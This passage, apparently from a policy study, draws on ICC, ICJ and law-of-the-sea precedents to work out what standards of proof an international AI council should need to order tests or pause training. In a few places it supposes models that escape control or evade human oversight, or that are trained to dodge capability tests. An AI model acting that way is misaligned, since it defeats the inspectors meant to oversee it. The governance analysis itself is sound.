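The inspectorate could most easily borrow a published method. It could adapt OHCHR's rule on corroboration and require, for example, that a capability finding rest on a result from its own tests and at least one independent line of evidence. The rule would need to define independence. Two laboratories that run the same public benchmark are like two charities that interviewed the same survivor, because leaked answers would inflate both scores. A second team with different tasks would be a much better check, as would records of what the model had done in ordinary use. Inspectors with access to the model can also run new tests whenever the existing evidence is unclear, which investigators of a massacre cannot do.

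The inspectorate should also report how sure it is, not only that the evidence met its minimum standard. The UN has done this within a single report. In March 2024 Pramila Patten, its special representative on sexual violence in conflict, reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that sexual violence had occurred during the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, and "clear and convincing information" that some hostages had suffered it. The inspectorate could grade an AI finding in the same way. Inspectors might have clear and convincing evidence that a model can exploit known software flaws, but only reasonable grounds to believe that it can discover new ones in a power grid. A council would then know which part of the finding needed more work before it imposed anything burdensome.

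Goldstone's experience suggests that inspectors who could not get access should also list the innocent explanations that the missing evidence might have supported. If a developer withheld its training data, for instance, the report should state that inspectors could not rule out leaked test answers as an explanation. The treaty could also specify who may ask for a finding to be reopened and what new evidence would justify it. A chair who changed their mind would then have a formal alternative to announcing it in a newspaper. Publishing technical dissent alongside the main finding would be uncomfortable, but better than having it leak, as happened with the Douma investigation.

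The consequences of a finding are harder to copy. Commissions can defend a low standard of proof because their findings do not themselves punish anyone or bind a state. A finding on reasonable grounds that a model had crossed a threshold could safely lead to compulsory access, a second round of tests or an order to preserve records. If the same finding automatically stopped a training run for a year, the inspectorate would be exercising a court's power without meeting a court's standard of proof. The OPCW avoids this by leaving penalties to a vote of its members, though that lets governments vote to protect their allies. Whichever body orders the halt should leave any charge of rule-breaking to a separate proceeding.

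## Can one procedure use a rising series of thresholds?

An investigating body can use different standards of proof for different decisions. The *Rome Statute* (1998), the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), contains four standards for a single case. Meeting the lowest lets the prosecutor start looking for evidence, and meeting the highest lets judges imprison someone for life.

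### From investigation to conviction

| Provision | Words of the treaty | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | "a reasonable basis to proceed with an investigation" | The prosecutor can open an investigation, question people and ask states for help |
| Article 58 | "reasonable grounds to believe that the person has committed a crime" | Arrest and detention, or a summons |
| Article 61 | "substantial grounds to believe that the person committed each of the crimes charged" | A trial |
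| Article 66 | "convinced of the guilt of the accused beyond reasonable doubt" | Conviction, with a sentence of up to life |

Under Article 15 of the Rome Statute, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court needs judges to agree that there is a reasonable basis for an investigation if no state or the UN Security Council has requested one. The prosecutor need not prove a case against any suspect at this point. When judges authorised an investigation in Kenya in 2010, they required only a "sensible or reasonable justification" for believing that crimes within the Court's jurisdiction had occurred.

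Under Article 58, the evidence must implicate a specific person, and the arrest must appear necessary to bring the suspect to court, protect the investigation or prevent further crimes. If a summons would be enough, the judges can issue one instead.

The third step is the confirmation of charges, a hearing where pre-trial judges decide whether the case should go to trial. The ICC's *Decision adjourning the hearing on the confirmation of charges* (2013) recalls that earlier judges had explained "substantial" using words such as "solid" and "real" as opposed to "imaginary". The ICC's *Decision on the confirmation of charges in absentia against Joseph Kony* (2025) says that because the prosecutor can still rely on written statements at this stage, the judges' findings are "presumptive", and only a trial can properly settle whether a witness is credible.

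A judge who took part in the pre-trial phase can't sit at the trial of the same case, so the trial judges have no earlier decision of their own to defend. The same rule would be a useful precaution in any treaty that lets one body make both a preliminary and a final finding.

### The Al Bashir warrant

In July 2008 the prosecutor asked for a warrant against Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, over crimes against three ethnic groups in Darfur. The pre-trial judges issued it in March 2009 for war crimes and crimes against humanity. They left out genocide, over one judge's dissent.

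The prosecutor had no direct proof of genocidal intent and asked the judges to infer it. The majority set out its test in two consecutive paragraphs that differ subtly. In the first, the "only reasonable conclusion" from the evidence had to be that there were reasonable grounds to believe the intent existed. That could be harmless, since judges should be sure that even a low standard has been met, and two Sudanese groups defended the decision this way in their appeal submissions. In the second, the request failed if genocidal intent was "only one of several reasonable conclusions", which meant the judges had to be sure of the intent itself.

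The appeals judges unanimously reversed this in the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2010). They reasoned that if genocidal intent is the only reasonable conclusion, no reasonable doubt about it remains, so the prosecutor has already met the standard for a conviction. For a warrant, they pointed to a test from the European Court of Human Rights, under which the facts need only satisfy an objective observer that the person "may have committed" the offence. Judge Anita Ušacka had made much the same objection in her 2009 dissent. She thought the inference had to be reasonable but did not have to be the only reasonable one.

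The majority had observed, for example, that Sudan's government could have had several reasons to conceal what happened in Darfur, including a wish to hide war crimes. This was a sensible point that might have defeated the genocide charge at trial, but at the warrant stage it was only something the prosecutor still had to investigate.

The appeals judges sent the question back, and the ICC issued a second warrant in July 2010, this time including genocide. By then al-Bashir had been wanted for other crimes for 16 months, so the mistake had little effect on his arrest. The American Society of International Law noted that the prosecutor could also have tried to add genocide later, at the confirmation of charges.

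An AI body could make the same mistake with worse results. Suppose a model scores surprisingly high on a hacking test, and inspectors ask a council for access to the training data. The developer replies that the answers may have leaked into that data, which is a reasonable explanation. If the council refuses access because real hacking ability isn't the only reasonable explanation, nobody will check the data for leaked answers. At this step the council should ask whether real ability is *a* reasonable explanation. The treaty could forbid the council to refuse an investigative step merely because of a doubt that the step would help resolve.

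The opposite mistake is also possible, because almost any odd result has some alarming explanation that a clever inspector can make sound reasonable. As ASIL also pointed out, the appeals judges explained the flaws in the 2009 test without defining "reasonable grounds" themselves, so they offered little help here. Negotiators could reduce the difficulty by listing the kinds of evidence that would normally be enough for each step.

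### Laurent Gbagbo's case

The case against Laurent Gbagbo, a former president of Côte d'Ivoire, went through all four steps. Gbagbo had refused to accept defeat by Alassane Ouattara in the November 2010 election, and about 3,000 people died in the violence that followed. Judges authorised an investigation in October 2011 and issued a warrant for his arrest seven weeks later. He arrived in The Hague on 30 November.

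The case first ran into trouble at the confirmation hearing in February 2013. The prosecutor relied on 45 incidents to show an attack on civilians, and for most of them the only proof was anonymous hearsay in press articles and in reports by charities and the UN. The ICC judges gave such material little weight because they could not assess the sources and could rarely tell whether two sources were independent.

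Under Article 61, judges can confirm a charge, decline to confirm it, or adjourn so that the prosecutor can look for more evidence. In June 2013 two of the three judges chose to adjourn. They considered the evidence "apparently insufficient" but not hopeless, and accepted that earlier rulings might have led the prosecutor to expect a more lenient approach. They also set out what was missing, including who on Gbagbo's side had adopted the alleged policy of attacking Ouattara's supporters, and how and when they had done so. The prosecutor had until 15 November to disclose new evidence, according to an ICC press release.

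A year after the adjournment, a majority of the judges confirmed four charges (ICC, *Pre-Trial Chamber I commits Laurent Gbagbo to trial*, 2014). Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert dissented because she found the evidence "still insufficient". She did not dispute that forces loyal to Gbagbo had committed horrendous crimes, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *Gbagbo ICC trial a step forward in fight against impunity*.

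The trial began in January 2016. Three years later, after hearing 82 prosecution witnesses, the trial judges acquitted Gbagbo and his co-defendant, Charles Blé Goudé, by two votes to one, without hearing a defence case. The majority found that the prosecutor had not shown a common plan that included crimes against civilians, or a policy of attacking them. The prosecutor appealed, arguing among other things that the trial judges had not clearly defined the standard of proof for ending a case at that stage. In March 2021 the appeals judges upheld the acquittals by majority.

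The acquittal doesn't mean the earlier judges were wrong to let the case proceed. A series of rising standards will always stop some cases at the last step, or that step would be pointless. But the alleged policy was already on the list of gaps in 2013, and six years later the trial judges were still not satisfied about it. An AI body would do well to adjourn with a precise list of the tests it wants, instead of choosing between a weak finding and no finding. It should also decide in advance which items on the list are essential, and close the case if the inspectors can't supply them.

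### Kony, Duterte and Banda

Joseph Kony led the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that terrorised northern Uganda. The Court issued a warrant for him in July 2005 and confirmed 39 charges against him on 6 November 2025, while he was still a fugitive. His appointed lawyer had asked the judges to suspend the case without a decision because nobody could find Kony to take his instructions, but the judges refused. The Court can confirm charges in a suspect's absence but can't try anyone that way, so the case can't proceed unless someone arrests Kony.

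The case against Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, has moved much faster. The ICC's *Situation in the Philippines* (2026) records that the judges issued a warrant on 7 March 2025, that Duterte was in the Court's custody five days later, and that on 23 April 2026 the judges unanimously confirmed all three counts of crimes against humanity. The counts concern killings in his "war on drugs". AFP's *Duterte pleads not guilty at start of blockbuster ICC trial* (2026) reports that he entered that plea when the trial opened on 30 November. Even with the suspect in custody and the judges unanimous, the case took almost 21 months to get from warrant to trial.

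A case can also weaken after passing a threshold. In 2011 the Court confirmed war crimes charges against Abdallah Banda, a Sudanese rebel, over an attack on peacekeepers in Darfur. In July 2026 prosecutors wrote that there were "no longer substantial grounds" to prosecute him, according to AFP's *ICC prosecutor drops charges against Darfur rebel leader* (2026). They had stopped believing two key witnesses, and a new witness had given evidence that could help clear Banda.

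The judges weren't persuaded that the evidence had deteriorated that far. ABC News' *ICC drops war crimes case against fugitive Sudan rebel Abdallah Banda* (2026) reports that they ended the case anyway, because a trial could not be fair if the prosecutor refused to present the case. By then 103 victims had waited more than 15 years. An AI treaty would need a clearer rule for withdrawing an earlier finding, particularly if the body that asked for a restriction no longer thinks it is justified and the body that imposed it still does.

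### What the steps cost

The most obvious drawback is delay. The prosecutor waited two years for a decision that included genocide in the al-Bashir warrant, even though a warrant requires only the second-lowest standard of proof. Opinio Juris' *Pre-Trial Chamber Must Reconsider Genocide Charges Against Bashir* (2010) called the length of the appeal alone "absurd", because the judges took nearly eight months to produce 18 pages, 13 of them background. Such delays would be too long for an AI council, because the computing power needed for a given capability falls so quickly. A treaty with several steps would need a deadline for each and a rule for what happens if the council misses one.

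Another drawback is that the public may treat an early finding as a verdict. When the appeals judges ruled on the al-Bashir warrant, Judge Erkki Kourula had to explain that they were not deciding whether al-Bashir was guilty of genocide, according to The National. Journalists can also confuse the standards. AFP's *ICC confirms charges against Ugandan warlord Kony* said the judges found "reasonable grounds" to believe that Kony was responsible for 29 of the charges. They had in fact found substantial grounds, as ASIL reported. Few readers would notice the error or know which standard is higher.

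Early findings also tend to last. An unsigned *International Criminal Court case tracker*, updated in November 2026, lists 77 defendants, with 15 convicted and 33 still at large. For most of the 77, the Court has decided only that there was enough evidence for some preliminary step.

A finding that a company's model may help people build weapons would probably affect its customers and share price within hours, even if the council explained that it had applied only a preliminary standard. The council could keep the first steps confidential, as the ICC did with Duterte's arrest warrant for the first four days, but secrecy would make it harder for rival governments to check that the council was treating everyone alike. A neutral name such as "order for further tests" might help more, because "preliminary trigger finding" suggests that the council is already leaning towards a result.

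Gbagbo was harmed most, spending more than seven years in the Court's custody before his acquittal. Reasonable grounds were enough to arrest him, and that standard is easy to defend for a brief detention, but his continued through every later step. Although the Court's rules require pre-trial judges to review detention at least every 120 days, the evidence of guilt need not grow stronger from one review to the next. In 2022 the Court also rejected a compensation claim from Blé Goudé, his co-defendant.

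### Matching the measure to the proof

The principle behind the Rome Statute's steps is that a more intrusive measure needs stronger proof. Looking for evidence burdens people less than arresting someone, so the prosecutor can do it with weaker proof. The proof required depends on the burden of the measure, not the gravity of the suspected crime or capability.

A measure becomes more intrusive the longer it lasts, as Gbagbo's detention illustrates. If a treaty allowed a two-week pause on reasonable grounds and let the council renew it without limit, the council could impose a year-long halt on reasonable grounds. The council should therefore need better evidence for each renewal, and the pause should lapse if the inspectors have learned nothing new. Whether the measure can be undone also matters. A developer can resume a paused training run from a saved copy, but can't recover trade secrets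 that an inspector has leaked.

The early steps also have to produce evidence. Otherwise they only cause delay, and the body reaches the last step with the same weak evidence it had at the start. An ICC investigation gives the prosecutor access to witnesses and documents that may support a warrant. For an AI body, compulsory access to a model would serve the same purpose. A fine or a public warning would add pressure but wouldn't help inspectors find out what the model can do.

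The ICC's procedure also benefits from having a fixed past event to gather evidence about, which a capability finding lacks. According to ASIL's summary, one of the charges against Gbagbo was that his side shelled a densely populated part of Abidjan on 17 March 2011. Witnesses might forget or lie, but later events could not change whether the shelling took place, so the prosecutor could add whatever she found in 2013 to what she had in 2011.

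A model in training keeps changing. By the time a council has considered test results from March, the developer may have trained the model for another four months, connected it to new tools or taught it to refuse the test questions. Five suggestive results from five versions of a model are weaker evidence than five from the same version. A model usually keeps its abilities as training continues, so a convincing demonstration of an ability in March is still good evidence in July. A March test that didn't find the ability is only weak evidence that the model lacks it in July. A developer that was cleared at an early step could therefore cross the threshold before the council reached the next step.

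Inspectors could preserve a copy of one version and keep testing it, and evidence about that copy would build up much as it does in a criminal case. But the council would have to decide about the version still in training, which might be far more capable by then. To keep the two versions the same, the council would have to stop training while the inspectors worked. Stopping training is the most intrusive measure in the series, and the council would be imposing it before it had the proof that measure is supposed to require.

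## Can an activity be stopped before the facts are settled?

International courts can order a state to stop or limit an activity before they decide whether it is lawful. These orders, called provisional measures, are meant to prevent harm that a later judgment couldn't undo. In March 1999 Germany asked the ICJ to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German national. The authorities had not told him of his right to consular help when they arrested him. The next day, without a hearing, the Court ordered the United States to take every measure it could to delay the execution. Arizona executed LaGrand that day. In 2001 the Court held that its provisional measures bind states.

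An AI council would face a similar problem if inspectors needed a month to test a model that its developer was still training. Courts order provisional measures on much less proof than a judgment requires, but the applicant must also show that waiting would be dangerous.

### Five conditions

The ICJ's Statute allows provisional measures if "circumstances so require" but doesn't specify which circumstances. Verfassungsblog (2025) lists five conditions that the Court has developed in its case law:

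- The Court appears to have jurisdiction over the dispute.
- The rights that the applicant wants to protect are plausible.
- The measures have a link to those rights.
- The rights are at risk of irreparable harm.
- The matter is urgent, meaning that the harm could well happen before the final judgment.

A request must meet all five conditions, so the Court can refuse it as soon as one fails. *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* criticises the Court for discussing only a few of the conditions in three recent refusals. In an opinion in Mexico's case against Ecuador, one judge similarly argued that the Court should not always reject a request because one condition is missing (ICJ, 2024). This would matter to an AI developer too, since customers would not learn whether the evidence against its model was any good if a council refused a halt only for lack of urgency.

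The first condition can end a case before anyone looks at the evidence. In 2025 Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates of complicity in genocide in Darfur and asked for provisional measures. The Court refused in May because the Emirates had opted out of the clause that gives the Court jurisdiction over genocide disputes. Similarly, an AI council could not pause a training run in a country outside the treaty, even if the test results were alarming.

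A court can order only measures that are linked to the right they are meant to protect. Under the same condition, if inspectors had evidence that one model could design a pathogen, the council could restrict that model but not freeze its developer's other work.

### From possible rights to evidence of intent

The ICJ first made plausibility an explicit condition in *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (2009). Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad accused of torture, was under house arrest in Senegal. Belgium wanted Senegal to try him or send him to Belgium for trial. Senegal's president had told journalists that he would not keep Habré indefinitely and might send him elsewhere if other governments did not pay for a trial. Belgium asked the Court to make sure that Habré stayed in Senegal.

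The Court found Belgium's rights plausible because they were "grounded in a possible interpretation" of the Convention against Torture. This test was a question of law and very easy to pass. The judges did not ask whether Habré had tortured anyone or whether Senegal had broken the treaty.

The Court still refused Belgium's request, by thirteen votes to one, because it was not urgent. Senegal's representative had solemnly promised that Habré would not leave while the case was pending, and Belgium had said that such a promise could be enough. The Court left Belgium free to make a new request if the facts changed. Senegal kept its promise, and a special court in Dakar convicted Habré in 2016.

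The ICJ's order of April 2017 in Ukraine's case against Russia made the test harder to meet. Ukraine accused Russia of supplying armed groups that had shelled civilians and shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, and it relied on a treaty against financing terrorism. The treaty covers funding only if the provider intends or knows that the funds will be used for terrorism. For some attacks, it also requires that the purpose be to intimidate a population or put pressure on a government.

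The ICJ accepted that the attacks had killed and injured many civilians, but it refused to order measures on terrorism financing because Ukraine had not given it "a sufficient basis to find it plausible" that the required intention, knowledge and purpose were present. Pocar disagreed (*Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Pocar*). A criminal tribunal had already inferred the purpose of spreading terror from the circumstances of an attack, so he thought it at least plausible that the Court could do the same.

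Ukraine did better with its claims of racial discrimination in Crimea. The Court found them plausible with respect to Russia's ban on the Mejlis, a representative body of the Crimean Tatars, and to limits on education in Ukrainian, and it ordered provisional measures on both. In its final judgment in January 2024, the Court held that the ban had not been racial discrimination, but that Russia had violated the 2017 order by keeping it in place. A state must obey provisional measures even if the accusation behind them later fails. A developer would need to know whether an interim halt would bind it in the same way.

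### Two genocide orders

T.wai (2020) records that Myanmar tried to use the 2017 order when The Gambia asked for provisional measures to protect the Rohingya. Myanmar argued that genocide was such a grave charge that the Court should ask whether genocidal intent was plausibly the *only* inference from the evidence. The Gambia replied that this would amount to deciding the case at the start.

In its order of January 2020, the ICJ declined to decide whether genocidal intent existed. It held that the gravity of the allegations did not require it to do so, because provisional measures are meant to protect both sides' rights until the final decision. The Court relied mainly on the UN mission's reports and also noted Myanmar's admission that its forces might have used disproportionate force. According to Opinio Juris' *ICJ Order on Provisional Measures* (2020), the Court unanimously ordered Myanmar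 to prevent genocidal acts, make sure that its armed forces committed none, preserve evidence and report back.

In *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Kress*, Kress agreed with the Court and described its plausibility standard as low. Kress, whom Myanmar had chosen as a judge for the case, even wondered whether a graver charge should need less proof at this stage, because more is at stake if the court does nothing. Five of the six judges who dissented from the genocide finding in November 2026, including Kress, had voted for the 2020 order. Their votes were consistent because they could think that the Rohingya needed protection without being convinced that Myanmar had committed genocide.

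South Africa sued Israel at the ICJ over the war in Gaza on 29 December 2023, and the Court ordered provisional measures four weeks later. The judges cited UN figures of 25,700 Palestinians killed and about 1.7 million displaced, and statements by Israeli leaders, such as the defence minister's announcement of a "complete siege". They concluded that "at least some of the rights claimed by South Africa" were plausible. The Court ordered Israel to prevent genocidal acts and incitement, enable aid to enter, preserve evidence and report within a month. It did not order Israel to suspend its military operations, which South Africa had requested.

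Many people took the order to mean that Israel was plausibly committing genocide. For example, Real Instituto Elcano's *Prospects and implications of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruling* reported that the judges had confirmed it was "plausible that Israel is violating its obligations". Joan Donoghue, the Court's president at the time of the order, corrected this reading in an interview that April. The Court "did not decide that the claim of genocide was plausible", she said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former ICJ President clarifies court's ruling on South Africa's case against Israel* (2024). She explained that the Palestinians had a "plausible right" to protection from genocide and that South Africa had the right to bring the claim, according to BBC's *Former head of ICJ explains ruling on genocide case against Israel*. Even the podcast listing for that interview, *Joan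 Donoghue* (2024), repeated the misreading by referring to "a plausible case for Israel to answer".

### Must the right be plausible, or the claim?

Donoghue's account fits the words of the order but is harder to reconcile with its reasoning. The Genocide Convention plainly protects Palestinians from genocide, as it protects every national, ethnic, racial or religious group. If the Court had asked only whether that right existed, it would not have needed casualty figures or ministers' speeches. Yet it spent eight paragraphs on them and then found "the facts and circumstances" sufficient. Judge Bhandari openly treated Israel's conduct as relevant to plausibility in a declaration included in the ICJ's *Summary of the Order of 26 January 2024* (2024).

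Israel and Myanmar both argued that the accusation itself had to be plausible, as well as the rights claimed. Their concern was reasonable, because if only the right matters, almost any member of the Genocide Convention could satisfy this condition against any other by citing the treaty. But a strict test of the accusation would be unfair to the applicant, which would have to prove intent within weeks, usually before the accused state had disclosed any of its records.

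In practice the Court seems to want some evidence that a breach may be happening, but it has not settled how much. *Genocide Without Intent?* (2026), a law journal article, criticises the test as mysterious and notes that the Court ordered measures in both genocide cases although intent is the essence of the crime. The 2017 and 2020 orders are especially hard to reconcile, since only Ukraine had to provide evidence of a mental element. The available evidence may explain part of the difference. A UN mission had already reported factors in Myanmar that supported an inference of genocidal intent, while Russia could point out that the international bodies Ukraine relied on had never described the attacks as terrorism.

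The text of an AI treaty would need to resolve this ambiguity. Every member would have a right to stop the others from training models beyond the threshold, so a test that covered only rights would exclude nobody. The treaty should require some evidence that the particular model has the capability or may soon gain it. It should not require evidence on every part of the definition, because the pause would be meant to find out whether the model meets it. The council should avoid the word "plausible" in its orders and state in the first paragraph of each order what it has not decided.

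### Fish, plutonium and oil

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives judges more freedom. They can order provisional measures to protect a party's rights or to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, a ground that Ireland (2001) stressed in one request. Laing (1999), a judge at the law of the sea tribunal, wrote that the central question under the convention is whether a measure is appropriate, not whether the harm is irreparable.

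In the *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (ITLOS, 1999), Australia and New Zealand asked the tribunal to stop Japan's experimental fishing. Japan was catching tuna beyond its agreed quota, partly to learn whether the stock was recovering. The experiment therefore risked harming the stock it was meant to study. A developer could create a similar risk by training a larger model to learn whether larger models are dangerous. Japan asked instead for six months of negotiations, after which independent scientists would settle any remaining disagreement.

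All three governments agreed that the stock was severely depleted, but they disagreed about whether it was recovering. The tribunal heard a fisheries scientist, whom Japan's lawyer cross-examined, but could not resolve that question in the four weeks it had. In ITLOS's *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases (Provisional Measures)*, the judges cited this scientific uncertainty and called for "prudence and caution". They limited each country to its last agreed quota, which was 6,065 tonnes a year for Japan. Japan could continue its experiment without the others' consent only if it counted the catch against that quota.

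A year later an arbitral tribunal found that it had no jurisdiction over the dispute and revoked the measures. Until then, Japan had been bound by a limit based on only apparent jurisdiction. The order did fairly modest harm, because Japan's fleet could continue its ordinary fishing.

Uncertainty did not have the same effect in ITLOS's *The MOX Plant Case* (2001). Britain was about to open a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, to make nuclear fuel from plutonium and uranium. *The Mox Plant Case* (2003) describes how Ireland, which feared pollution, asked the tribunal to suspend the plant's authorisation immediately. The tribunal refused on 3 December, about two weeks before the planned opening.

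The judges considered only the short period before an arbitral tribunal could take over the case, and they did not think the situation urgent enough to stop the plant. Britain had also promised not to export fuel from it until the following summer. The tribunal again called for "prudence and caution", but this time it ordered the two governments to cooperate. Greenpeace's *United Nations tribunal judgement should stop UK plutonium MOX plant* (2001) quotes the terms, which required the governments to exchange information, monitor risks and devise measures against pollution. Their first reports were due three days before the plant's planned opening.

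The same phrase supported a catch limit in one case and consultations in the other. The parties in the tuna case agreed that serious harm had already happened, whereas Britain denied that its plant would cause any. An AI council would have a stronger case for an interim limit if the developer accepted some of the worrying facts, such as a high score on a hacking test, and disputed only what they meant.

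In 2015 a special chamber of the tribunal considered Côte d'Ivoire's request to stop all work on offshore oil fields that Ghana was already developing in waters both countries claimed. The chamber barred new drilling but let work continue where drilling had already taken place. Stopping that work could have cost Ghana and its contractors a great deal of money, and could have endangered the sea because idle equipment deteriorates. Ghana began producing oil from one of the fields in 2016, using wells it had drilled before the order.

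The final judgment in September 2017 largely accepted Ghana's position on the boundary and found that it had not violated Côte d'Ivoire's rights. Ghana had therefore lost almost two and a half years of new drilling in an area that was mostly its own. If the chamber had granted the full stop, the mistake would have been much more expensive.

The closest equivalent for AI would be a ban on starting new training while existing services continue. Stopping a training run is usually safer than abandoning a half-finished oil well, since the developer can resume from a saved copy. Switching off a model that hospitals or power companies already use could be dangerous, so the council should need a separate reason to do that.

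### A short halt on weak evidence

Plausibility is a low standard, and the cases against many harmless models would meet it. A council could defend a halt on that basis only if the other conditions ruled out most cases. Requiring a risk of irreparable harm would rule out few, because a government could allege that any leading model might escape human control, and that harm is irreparable by definition.

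The council would therefore have to filter cases mainly by urgency. As in the MOX case, it should ask what could happen in the training run during the time it needs to reach a decision. Suppose inspectors need three weeks to test a model. If the developer plans to begin a larger stage of training in two months, the council can let current work continue during the tests. If the larger stage begins on Friday, a three-week hold on it would be reasonable.

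The risk of irreparable harm also depends on the type of activity. Publishing a model's weights clearly carries this risk, because nobody can recall every copy. Training carries it only if the model could escape or someone could steal it during the run, or if further training would produce a model that the developer could not contain. A council should therefore be more willing to ban publication on thin evidence than to stop training. Ordering a developer to preserve test logs and saved copies is even easier to justify, and the ICJ similarly ordered both Myanmar and Israel to preserve evidence.

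The ICJ's orders normally remain in force until the final judgment, so they are a poor guide to how long a halt to training should last. The 2020 order against Myanmar lasted almost seven years, until the ruling that *The World Must Act to Deliver on the "World Court's" Rohingya Ruling* (Tun Khin, 2026) urges governments to enforce. That order told Myanmar not to commit crimes, so its length did not stop any legitimate activity. A halt to training would also stop lawful and useful work, so it should have a fixed end date, and any renewal should require new facts, as Belgium's second request did.

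New facts may come quickly. Al-Haq's *Beyond the Orders* (2025) counts three orders in South Africa's case, the last in May 2024. In the last order, the Court told Israel to halt its offensive in Rafah "which may inflict" destructive conditions of life on Palestinians in Gaza. Judges disagreed publicly about whether this banned the whole offensive or only operations that would have that effect. An order to "stop training" could lead to a similar dispute, because developers also train models in small experiments and adjust them after the main run. The council would need to name the model, the computers and the kinds of work that must stop.

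A treaty could also make each government responsible for restraining its own developers before the council acts. The precedent would be the duty to prevent genocide. Pavlopoulos explains in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide* (2026) that a state may be in breach of this duty when there is a serious risk of genocide. A similar duty for AI would help most in the days before the council could meet. The ICJ took ten weeks to issue its first order against Myanmar and fourteen weeks to refuse Belgium's request.

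A promise could sometimes make a halt unnecessary, as it did when Senegal promised not to let Habré leave. Völkerrechtsblog's *Reinventing an Unfortunate Invention* notes that the ICJ also found no urgency in Mexico's case against Ecuador, where Ecuador had promised to protect Mexico's embassy. Other governments could easily have learned if Habré had left Senegal. Inspectors monitoring a data centre could check a developer's promise not to begin a larger training run almost as easily. They would find it much harder to check a promise to keep a model's weights secret, because an employee could break it by copying a file.

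## How can a tribunal find that harm will happen?

Courts mostly decide what has already happened, but a trigger finding may depend on what further training would produce. International tribunals have faced a similar problem in disputes over smelters, dams and factories, when one government wanted to stop a project before it did damage. They have rarely found future harm proved. The rules that worked better required proof of something easier to establish, such as a present risk or a measured level of pollution.

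### The Trail smelter

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted down the Columbia valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada and the United States referred the dispute to three arbitrators. In 1938 they awarded $78,000 for harm done since 1932, according to InforMEA, an online database of environmental law. The United States had claimed about $2 million.

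In 1941 the arbitrators turned to future harm and held that no state may let fumes from its territory injure a neighbour when the case is "of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. That test suits past damage, because botanists can examine scorched trees, but it is much less clear how anyone could have convincing evidence of an injury that hasn't occurred.

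The arbitrators found that the smelter had done no damage since their first award, but they still imposed permanent controls, relying on records of earlier damage and three years of tests on how the fumes travelled. A recorder near the border measured sulphur dioxide. If it showed at least 0.3 parts per million for two consecutive 20-minute periods in the growing season, and the wind was unfavourable, the smelter had to cut its emissions by four tons of sulphur an hour. In the worst conditions it had to shut down. Nobody had to prove each time that the crops would suffer, because the arbitrators had settled the link between fumes and damage when they chose the threshold.

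### A danger that was not certain enough

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned it that October. It feared for Budapest's drinking water, much of which comes from wells beside the river, and for groundwater and wildlife further upstream.

In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), Hungary pleaded necessity, a rule that can excuse a state for breaking an obligation. According to the headnote, the state must face a "grave and imminent peril" to an essential interest, and breaking the obligation must be the only way to protect it.

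The judges accepted that a peril is a risk, so Hungary did not have to wait for damage. But Hungary had to show that the peril existed in 1989, and fear of a possible peril was not enough. They also held that a distant danger could count as imminent if it was already "certain and inevitable" when the state acted. A government could therefore act decades ahead, but only if it could predict the harm with almost complete certainty.

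The International Court of Justice found, by fourteen votes to one, that Hungary had not been entitled to suspend and abandon the works. Hungary had shown serious uncertainty about the ecological effects, but the Court held that uncertainty alone could not establish a peril. Both governments had filed a large amount of scientific material, and the Court saw no need to decide whose science was better. It also noted that Hungary had other options, such as treating the water or adding gravel to the riverbed.

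The test is strict because necessity excuses breaking a treaty obligation. If an alarming study were enough, governments could escape almost any treaty they disliked. A council that halted training under powers its members had already granted would not need this excuse. But the judgment shows why a trigger that uses the word "imminent" should define it. A well-argued forecast that a model two generations ahead could evade human control might still be far from certain.

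### Pulp mills on the River Uruguay

In 1975 Argentina and Uruguay signed a treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, to manage the river that forms their border. The treaty required each country to tell a joint commission about any project that might seriously affect the water. Uruguay later authorised two pulp mills near the town of Fray Bentos. The Spanish company ENCE gave up its plan for that site, but the Finnish company Botnia opened its Orion mill in November 2007.

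Argentina sued in May 2006, before the Orion mill existed. By the time the Court ruled in April 2010, the mill had been running for more than two years, and much of the dispute had shifted from predictions to measurements.

Argentina argued mainly that Uruguay had authorised the mills without informing the commission and consulting Argentina as the treaty required, and that the Orion mill was polluting the river and harming its wildlife. It wanted Uruguay to dismantle the mill.

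On the second complaint, Argentina relied on the precautionary approach, the idea that governments should act against serious dangers without waiting for full scientific proof. It argued that this approach required Uruguay to prove that the mill would not cause significant damage. Uruguay contested that reading. In *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the International Court of Justice held that precaution might help to interpret the treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. The court still expected Uruguay to cooperate by producing relevant evidence it held.

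Argentina therefore had to prove pollution, one substance at a time.

| Substance | Argentina's claim | The Court's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Dissolved oxygen | The average fell to 3.8 milligrams per litre, below the commission's minimum of 5.6 | Unproved, because monitoring reports showed levels above the minimum |
| Phosphorus | The mill's discharges caused an algal bloom in February 2009 | Not established; the mill added about 15 of the 19,000 tonnes entering the river each year |
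| Phenols | Levels broke the limit after the mill opened | Too little evidence to blame the mill, since levels had broken the limit before |
| Nonylphenols | The mill released these hormone-disrupting chemicals | The evidence did not support the claim |
| Dioxins and furans | Levels of these long-lasting poisons rose | No clear evidence linked the rise to the mill |

Causation was usually the hardest part to prove. Farms and towns along the river already polluted it, so a high reading did not show where the pollution came from. Argentina needed to show that the water had changed and that the Orion mill was the cause.

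In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and cooperate but, by eleven votes to three, that it had not broken its duties to protect the environment. The mill stayed open, and Argentina's only remedy for the missing consultation was the Court's declaration that Uruguay had been at fault.

### The dissent on scientific evidence

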